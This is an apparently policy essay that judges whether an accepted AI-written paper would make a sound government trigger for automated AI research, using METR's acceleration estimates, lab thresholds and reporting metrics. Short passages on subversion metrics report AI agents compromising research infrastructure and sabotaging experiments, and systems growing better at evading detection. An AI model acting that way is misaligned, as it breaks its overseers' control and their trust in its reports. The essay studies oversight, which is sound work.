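To apply the criterion, a government would have to decide which venues count, how much people may contribute, whether the paper must be about AI, and what counts as passing. A loose version would be met as soon as any peer-reviewed venue accepted a paper for which an AI system supplied the idea, the experiments and most of the text. Stricter versions could count only papers accepted at main conferences, or forbid all human writing and editing.

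| Event | Any venue, some human editing allowed | Main conferences only, some human editing allowed | Any venue, no human editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl's tiny papers, March 2025 | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| The AI Scientist-v2's workshop paper, March 2025 | Fires only if good scores count as acceptance | Silent | Fires only if good scores count as acceptance |
| Carl's full-length workshop paper, April 2025 | Fires | Silent | Silent |
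| Zochi's ACL paper, May 2025 | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| Agents4Science, October 2025 | Fires up to 48 times | Silent | Unclear, because authors estimated AI's share themselves |
| OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, October 2026 | Silent (no peer review) | Silent | Silent |
| Faster progress at Anthropic, October 2025 to October 2026 | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The loose version would have fired first, for Carl's tiny papers. According to Sakana AI, reviewers had on average recommended rejecting them. The main-conference version would have fired two months later, for a paper whose figures and replies to reviewers were produced by people. The version that forbids human editing may still not have fired. None of the three would fire for the event in the last row, which is the closest to what governments want to know about.

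### METR's measurement of faster progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the evidence for that event. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

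The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could include models Anthropic never released because it knew when most employees had gained access to them.

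| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, and its team did not all agree on the final figure. The result was lower with all developers' models, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

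METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes from these figures that AI by itself makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. This fits a doubling in speed with AI contributing 80 per cent on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

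In informal polls, staff also estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how this could be consistent with a doubling. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

Cotra starts from the two sources of better models, more training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms normally supply a share *a* of progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, total progress doubles only if algorithms improve 1 + 1/*a* times as fast as before. For *a* between a half and two thirds, that is 2.5 to 3 times, the range Cotra considers reasonable. She widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

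Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times as much because improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She calls the result very uncertain, and the model is simple, but it shows that researchers can become much faster without progress speeding up as much.

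Outsiders have to take much of METR's report on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, forecasts and, as Cotra points out, METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. It disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

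All the estimates in the table are above 1, so the direction of the change is better established than its size. But the estimates are based on tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how far they apply to more open-ended work.

### A finished document says little about speed

Carl's and Sakana AI's papers went through review in March 2025, in the middle of METR's baseline period. By METR's measure, Anthropic was still improving its models at the old pace then. Kirgis and colleagues published the two clear rejections of papers by Claude Opus 4.8 in August 2026, the month METR began its work at Anthropic. So experts rejected AI-written papers even after progress had sped up, though reviewers had accepted some before it did. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic had stronger models than Opus 4.8, and these might have written better papers.

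AI has so far accelerated research mainly by helping people. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life". A criterion that requires AI to complete a whole study alone would miss this help, however much it speeds up a laboratory's work.

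A system that can produce a paper should, up to a point, be able to help a laboratory with the coding, experiments and analysis that a paper requires. But that is no reason to wait for the paper, because AI can give useful help with coding long before it has good judgement about what to study. In November 2026 METR updated its measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete, and added some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

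### False alarms

A trigger should fire when the danger it is meant to signal is present or close. Sakana AI's paper would have set one off in March 2025. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still judged the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models to be low, though it thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The trigger would therefore have fired at least 16 months before the danger. Whether that alarm was false or only early depends on what a government could have done in the meantime.

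The trigger would later have gone off many times over work unrelated to AI research. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from one prompt to one agent.

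OpenAI posted the manuscripts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, without peer review. It warned that results without a computer-checked proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). If journals accept even a tenth of them, the loose version of the criterion will be met about 70 times by work on mathematics. These results are strong evidence of what AI can do with a well-posed problem, but much weaker evidence about frontier AI development, where people still choose the problems and large experiments take time.

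A government could restrict the criterion to papers about AI, which would exclude the mathematics. The number of papers would still be a problem, because papers in general have become so easy to produce. On 1 October the preprint server arXiv, where researchers in many fields post papers before or without peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. At that rate, one person would need 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Times Higher Education reported in November that they rose again in October, to 42,152.

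These figures cover many subjects, and nobody knows how many of the papers AI wrote. But if AI wrote one in a hundred of October's submissions and one in five of those later passed peer review, that month alone would set off the trigger about 84 times.

### Work that laboratories do not publish

The acceleration at Anthropic is the clearest case of a missed alarm, and it was hard to see from outside by any method. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) compares Anthropic's public models with its internal ones. He thinks one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the internal models make that argument untenable, and recent ones raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old one.

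Laboratories have good commercial reasons not to publish such work, since a research paper would help competitors even more than the evidence Anthropic redacted. OpenAI announced at a product launch that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained Luna, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card does not mention it.

Outsiders eventually get the same models and write papers with them, so the public record catches up, but with a delay and perhaps only in part. Because of Anthropic's limits on Fable 5, papers by outsiders could make the model look weaker at AI research than it is inside the company.

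### Setting off the trigger and avoiding it

A trigger that obliges a government to act gives some people a reason to set it off. A start-up might want the publicity, and a company that has fallen behind might want officials to slow down the companies ahead of it. Campaigners for a pause in AI development could also set it off.

Getting a substandard paper accepted through repeated submissions would cost little. At the NeurIPS false positive rate of 17 per cent, 16 independent substandard submissions would have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one acceptance. At about $140 per paper, the figure for The AI Scientist-v2, all 16 would cost about $2,200. If worse drafts each had only a 5 per cent chance, reaching the same 95 per cent would take 59 submissions and about $8,300.

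Avoiding the trigger is easier still. If the rule counts only papers with no human editing, a developer can avoid it by having a person correct one citation. Under any of the rules, a developer can withdraw a paper before the final decision, as Sakana AI did for ethical reasons, or never submit it. The frontier laboratories have the least need to submit. Conferences can also unintentionally prevent the trigger from being met. Because ICLR bans purely AI-written papers, a developer that follows the rules can't meet the strictest version of the trigger at its main conference.

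A government could close some of these gaps by requiring developers to register every submission and hand over the logs of each run. That would address selective reporting and token edits. But it would require access to companies, and a government with that access could ask them directly how much AI is speeding up their work.

### What counts as written by AI

In early 2025 an "AI-written" paper was still unusual, but AI has since become part of ordinary research. According to figures cited by Chan and colleagues, 47 per cent of software developers use AI tools every day and AI generates half of Google's new code. Even when a machine-learning paper has human authors, therefore, an AI system may have programmed the experiments and drafted much of the text.

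AI's contribution to a paper can range from none to all of it, so a government would have to choose a threshold. Agents4Science relied on authors' own estimates of AI's share, and there is no agreed way to measure it. A person who supplies the central idea in one sentence may have made the most important contribution despite writing almost none of the paper.

One remedy is a strict rule that people may contribute nothing after the first prompt. This is clear, but it makes the trigger depend on details that have little to do with danger. A weak system's paper can set it off if nobody edits the paper, while a very capable system's paper won't if a researcher fixes one broken reference. The arXiv cap avoids this difficulty by applying to every submitter, regardless of who or what wrote the paper. That works for a server with too many submissions, but a trigger for automated research has to take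 authorship into account.

### The time that review takes

Leading conferences typically take three to four months from deadline to decision, and each has only one main deadline a year. A workshop can decide within weeks, but its acceptances are worth less. If progress becomes twice as fast, a four-month review will span as much improvement as eight months did before. If models' efficiency at research doubles every three months, as in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the best model available after a four-month review could be about 2.5 times as efficient as the one that wrote the paper.

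Evaluations outside peer review can also involve delays. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before it published anything. But it published a week after its work there ended, and its data included models that the public had never used, whereas a conference judges what one system could do months earlier. Public scrutiny without formal review can also be fast. Retraction Watch reported in October that OpenAI had withdrawn three of its mathematics manuscripts over a sign error, one day after releasing them.

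### The case for the criterion

Despite its many defects, the criterion has an advantage over the better measurements, because everyone can see when it has been met. Anyone can look up a conference's accepted papers at almost no cost. A minister or a voter can understand what happened without knowing what a benchmark index is. Companies don't have to open their records to confirm it, and they can't redact the result.

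In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the company plausibly exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public learned of this in November, and only because Anthropic had given METR access. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

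Company reports can be poor evidence for other reasons. In the May review, METR found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion partly because there were no public reports of the model automating any important field. The paper criterion is a crude way of watching for such reports.

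The criterion would also have given governments more time to prepare, because it would have been met in March 2025, 20 months before METR's report. Experts did not do much better than this crude signal would have. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had given a 50 per cent chance that AI would surpass the best human researchers before 2029. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all expected it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

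### What a government could have done in March 2025

Whether those 20 months would have been useful depends on what the government did with the signal. The signal could hardly have justified restricting frontier AI development, because the system behind it trained only small networks and its successful paper relied on a badly flawed test. Officials who ordered a laboratory to stop on that basis could not have said what danger they had found.

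An investigation would have been more proportionate, but it would have taken officials to the wrong companies. Sakana AI in Tokyo and the start-ups Autoscience and Intology were the ones with accepted papers, and none of them was developing a frontier model. Officials would have found human selection, programming errors and a low success rate in their systems, and would probably have concluded that there was little to worry about. That was true of those systems, but the conclusion could have made officials slower to look at Anthropic or OpenAI a year later.

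The government could also have begun to collect information from the leading laboratories, which would have been the best use of an early alarm. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems subvert instructions or controls, how companies distribute their compute, and how much of their research budget goes to capital rather than people. If such a system had existed by October 2025, officials could have compared the laboratories before and after progress sped up.

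A government did not need an accepted paper to start collecting information. The laboratories had openly announced that they wanted to automate AI research, and their computing budgets and coding tools were better evidence of their progress. The information is also worth collecting every year, whether or not a workshop accepts an AI-written paper. The first such paper would have been an acceptable reason to begin, but it adds little as a trigger because the only response it could justify was collecting information, which a government should have chosen to do anyway.

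Repeated alarms would have made matters worse, because officials who had looked into the first few would have had good reason to ignore the rest. By the end of October 2025, about when progress at Anthropic began to speed up, the loose version of the trigger could have fired for as many as 55 papers: four by Carl, three by Zochi and 48 at Agents4Science. None would have led to visible harm.

An accepted AI-written paper is informative as a trigger only if acceptance is more likely when AI has begun to speed up frontier development than when it has not. Suppose an official sees a 10 per cent chance that it has. If an acceptance is one and a half times as likely in that case as otherwise, one acceptance raises the chance to 14 per cent. Once AI-written papers pass review every month in either case, the chance stays at 10 per cent however many are accepted.

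A government could prevent this by having the trigger fire only once. It would then have fired in March 2025, for papers from systems that could not speed up a frontier laboratory. It would not have fired again over the following year and a half, while the pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled.

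## Whether a stricter criterion would work

Most defects of the paper criterion have an obvious fix. The table lists six fixes, with the evidence officials would need to apply each one and whether it would have set off the trigger by the end of November 2026.

| Repair | What officials need to see | Would it have fired? |
|---|---|---|
| Count only main conferences | The list of accepted papers | Yes, for Zochi's ACL paper in May 2025 |
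| Allow no human editing or selection | Logs of every run | No known case |
| Make developers register attempts in advance and report failures | The register, and records that show it is complete | No known case |
| Have outsiders rerun the code | Code, data and computing power | Arguably, for Carl's early papers, which university researchers checked |
| Have experts on the exact question grade the paper | The system, or a paper it wrote for the test | No; experts rejected both papers in August 2026 |
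| Require a laboratory to use the result in training a frontier model | Internal code, training records and decisions | Depends on what counts as a result |

### Better venues and stricter authorship

Counting only main-conference papers addresses the problem of lenient acceptance. If a paper has a 10 per cent chance of being good, a typical main-conference acceptance raises that chance to about 24 per cent, while acceptance at the workshop Sakana AI submitted to could raise it to 14 per cent at most. A government could go further and pay for two committees, as NeurIPS did in its experiments, and count only papers that both accept. If the committees' errors were independent, acceptance by both would raise the chance from 10 to about 46 per cent.

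Both committees would still judge a PDF without checking the code, and neither would see work that a laboratory did not release. The benefit may also shrink if, as Kirgis and colleagues expect, the growing number of AI-generated submissions makes conference reviewing worse.

A ban on human editing and selection would show what a system can do alone. The ban on selection would be harder to enforce, because a reviewer can't tell from a paper whether the developer generated one draft or 2,000. Unless officials can inspect the logs, they have to rely on the developer's account. Developers could also easily avoid the trigger by making a token edit.

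### Registered attempts and independent reruns

Registration solves the selection problem better than a ban does. A developer would announce a batch of papers in advance, and an outsider would draw some at random and submit them. At a conference with the error rates that NeurIPS measured in 2021, reviewers would accept an average of three or four out of 20 papers if all were substandard, and nine or ten if all were good.

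If the trigger required eight acceptances in 20 decisions, a system that wrote only substandard papers would set it off about 1.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 83 per cent for a system that wrote only good papers. This is much better than requiring a single acceptance, which 16 substandard submissions would achieve about 95 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, but papers from one system may share a fault that reviewers tend to miss.

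The register's reliability depends on how well it can be checked. A developer could test its system privately and register a batch only once the results looked good. Officials could detect this only if they knew what the developer had used its computing power for.

Independent reruns would catch misreported scores, but not a test set that overlaps with the training data. Reruns are also much harder at a frontier laboratory. An hour-long training run of a small network is easy to repeat, but repeating an experiment that used thousands of chips costs about as much as the original, and the company would have to hand over code that it wants to keep from competitors.

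### Expert grading and adoption by a laboratory

The strictest check on a paper's quality is grading by researchers who have studied the same question, as in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. The test can be repeated with a new question from any unpublished paper whose authors are willing to take part. But the grading takes experts days, so the team could study only two papers, and every step, from choosing the papers to interpreting the logs, requires human judgement.

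Used as a trigger, this test would have missed the acceleration at Anthropic, because agents were still failing it in August 2026. A stricter standard for papers reduces false alarms but makes a missed alarm more likely if AI speeds up a lab mainly by helping with code and experiments.

Only one of the six repairs, requiring a laboratory to use the result in training a frontier model, ties the trigger directly to frontier AI development. This requirement is hard to word. If code counts as a result, the trigger would fire constantly, because Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. If only a new training method counts, officials would have to establish who had the idea and how well the model would have done without it.

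Outsiders still cannot tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol's post-training run produced the Luna that customers use. The answer is in OpenAI's records, and officials who could read them would learn directly how the company uses AI in research, whether or not anyone had written a paper about it.

### Four measures based on a laboratory's records

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and recommend reporting four of them confidentially to governments. They also rate how feasible each metric is to collect and how sensitive the information would be.

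| Metric | What a company would report | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How much AI shaped decisions such as launching a large training run | Low to moderate | High |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of attempts by AI systems to subvert real research, for example by sabotaging experiments | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Compute distribution | Computing power for each kind of training, experiments, evaluation, the company's own AI use and its customers | Moderate to high | High |
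| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all R&D spending | High | Moderate |

For high-stakes decisions, staff would answer a short survey when they approve a training run or release a model, with questions such as whether AI drew up the options, whether people adopted its recommendation without significant changes, and how people oversaw the AI. This metric covers the choices that people at OpenAI and Anthropic still make themselves, so a sustained rise would be important. But the answers are subjective, and researchers may prefer to understate AI's part in their work.

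For each subversion incident, the company would record what the system attempted, how staff detected it, how much damage it did or could have done, and whether it seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood an instruction. OpenAI would probably have had to report the agents that compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026. The number of incidents indicates how much oversight the research needs, but is a poor measure of how fast the research is moving. The number could also fall either because systems behave better or because they have become better at avoiding detection.

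How an AI company divides its computing power between its own use and its customers' can show automation more directly, because agents that do research consume computing power. If the company's own AI use grows faster than its customers' use, it is probably automating more of its work, whereas growth in both may only mean that the company is expanding. More efficient models could make this measure less reliable, and companies may classify the same activity differently.

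The formula for capital share is

capital share = computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

Suppose a laboratory spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff and everything else, which gives a capital share of 75 per cent. If it replaces half of the $2 billion with agents that cost the same, the share rises to 87.5 per cent (7 of 8). But it would also rise to 87.5 per cent if the laboratory kept all its staff and spent another $8 billion on a training run (14 of 16). Compute distribution could be used to distinguish these cases, since the extra computing power would go to the laboratory's own agents in the first case and to training in the second.

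None of the four metrics measures how fast models are improving. To measure this, Chan and colleagues propose tracking how much less computing power models need each year to reach the same score. They rate this information as less sensitive than most of the four metrics, so companies might agree to publish it. However, it would not show whether AI had caused the improvement.

Chan and colleagues warn that no single metric perfectly tracks automation or its effects, so they recommend reading several together. For instance, they would be more concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also became more common. This is sensible advice for an analyst, but it is hard to turn into a trigger, which needs a condition that officials can agree on beforehand.

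Many of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened, and a small change in them can accompany a large change in the speed of research. If AI already did 90 per cent of the work instantly, automating another 5 per cent would double the maximum speed-up. Chan and colleagues suggest that high-level research direction, for example, could hold back everything else until AI learned to do it.

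### How Anthropic's threshold works

The leading laboratories already have their own thresholds for research automation. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold. One is to have models that could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five.

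The other requires Anthropic to see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

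An example in the policy shows how demanding this is. In a normal year, a company might triple both its computing power for training and the efficiency of its algorithms, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, or three normal years of algorithmic improvement (3 × 3 × 3). Doubling researchers' productivity would therefore not necessarily be enough, a point also made in the policy.

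In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an investor document filed on 10 November before its first public sale of shares, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation, which was that it had judged by its general pace of progress and by what it expected later models to do, not by the behaviour of the models it already had. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

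A criterion that counts expectations lets a company act before benchmark scores confirm that progress has sped up. Anthropic had reason to want this. In October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened before.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the expectation. According to Zinner, the filing does not identify the future models or give the size and timing of the acceleration, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment.

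A threshold of exactly two is also more precise than the measurements, since METR's estimates extend well above and below it. METR thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed earlier, by mid-July, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. People with access to the private data could reasonably disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed.

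### What companies do when they cross a threshold

Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and risk reports that at least one outside expert will review. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

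Until February 2026, Anthropic had a firmer policy of stopping training at a certain threshold unless it could be sure that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic's current, narrower commitment is to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

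Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The article does not link the pause to the threshold, and a pause in general release does not by itself prevent a company from using new models in its own research.

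OpenAI defines its first threshold by how much a model helps researchers, and takes the pace of progress into account only at the second. Chan and colleagues quote the 2025 version of its framework, in which a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if its effect, relative to 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model can reach the second level, "Critical", by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach.

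OpenAI's High level probably corresponds to a much smaller acceleration than Anthropic's threshold. One capable assistant per researcher would roughly double the available labour. In Ajeya Cotra's simple model, algorithms would then improve about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress would be about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

Even so, OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below the High level in July. By August, its research agents were running for far more hours than its researchers worked. These facts are compatible, because an agent's running time is not equivalent to an engineer's work, but OpenAI alone judges how much the agents help. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum essay, objects that self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators in the company's safety report for GPT-5.5.

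Google DeepMind's framework also covers research automation. The 2025 version, as Chan and colleagues describe it, recommends high security measures for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Stronger security makes theft of such a model less likely, but it does not slow the company's own research with it.

Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy compared progress with the period from 2018 to 2024, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold among the changes since the previous report. The new baseline may well be better. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects laboratories to modify or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless. He also expects them to act on an obvious risk their rules don't cover, which is somewhat reassuring but makes the written threshold matter less.

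A government could set a threshold that companies cannot change. The laws that Chan and colleagues discuss require disclosure instead. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes large developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute. Neither requirement sets a level of research automation at which officials have to respond.

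### Cost, secrecy and reliance on the companies

The effort required is the weakest objection to using internal records. METR's assessment of Anthropic took a little over half a year of one person's work. Five such assessments a year would take fewer than three full-time staff, not counting the time of the companies' own employees. Some metrics would take more work, especially subversion incidents, which companies may have to build systems to detect.

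Secrecy is a more serious problem. A competitor could learn a lot from how a laboratory divides its computing power, and in 2024 many companies stopped disclosing how much they use for initial training. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting industry-wide totals, but these could hide a change at one company. If five laboratories of equal size each used 10 per cent of their computing power for their own agents, and one doubled its share to 20 per cent, the industry figure would rise only to 12 per cent. Officials would need each company's figures, even if they published only the total.

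Those figures would still come from the companies. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that most information about AI and its risks has come from AI companies, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could understate its automation for fear of government intervention. A trigger would increase that temptation by attaching consequences to a high figure.

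Honest answers can be unreliable too. When METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey in May, it cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Outsiders can roughly check some numbers, for example by estimating computing power from a company's spending or headcount from LinkedIn. For the rest, officials would need inspectors with access to the original records. Even then the answer might be unclear, because METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

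### What accepted papers could still be used for

Accepted papers can still give officials a reason to look more closely, as long as acceptance alone does not require anyone to act. They are most useful as evidence about AI systems' research judgement, which a laboratory's accounts and computing records barely capture. If AI learned to set research directions well, capital share might hardly change at first, but agents' papers on open-ended questions should improve.

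Officials could therefore pay for author-graded tests every few months, using registered papers drawn at random. If agents began to pass a test they had failed in August 2026, the government could ask the laboratories for their latest figures early and find out whether unreleased models were doing the same work internally. Expert time would probably be the main limit on these tests. Outsiders could run most of them without a laboratory's help, but they would need Anthropic's cooperation to test models such as Fable 5, which the company restricts in frontier AI research.
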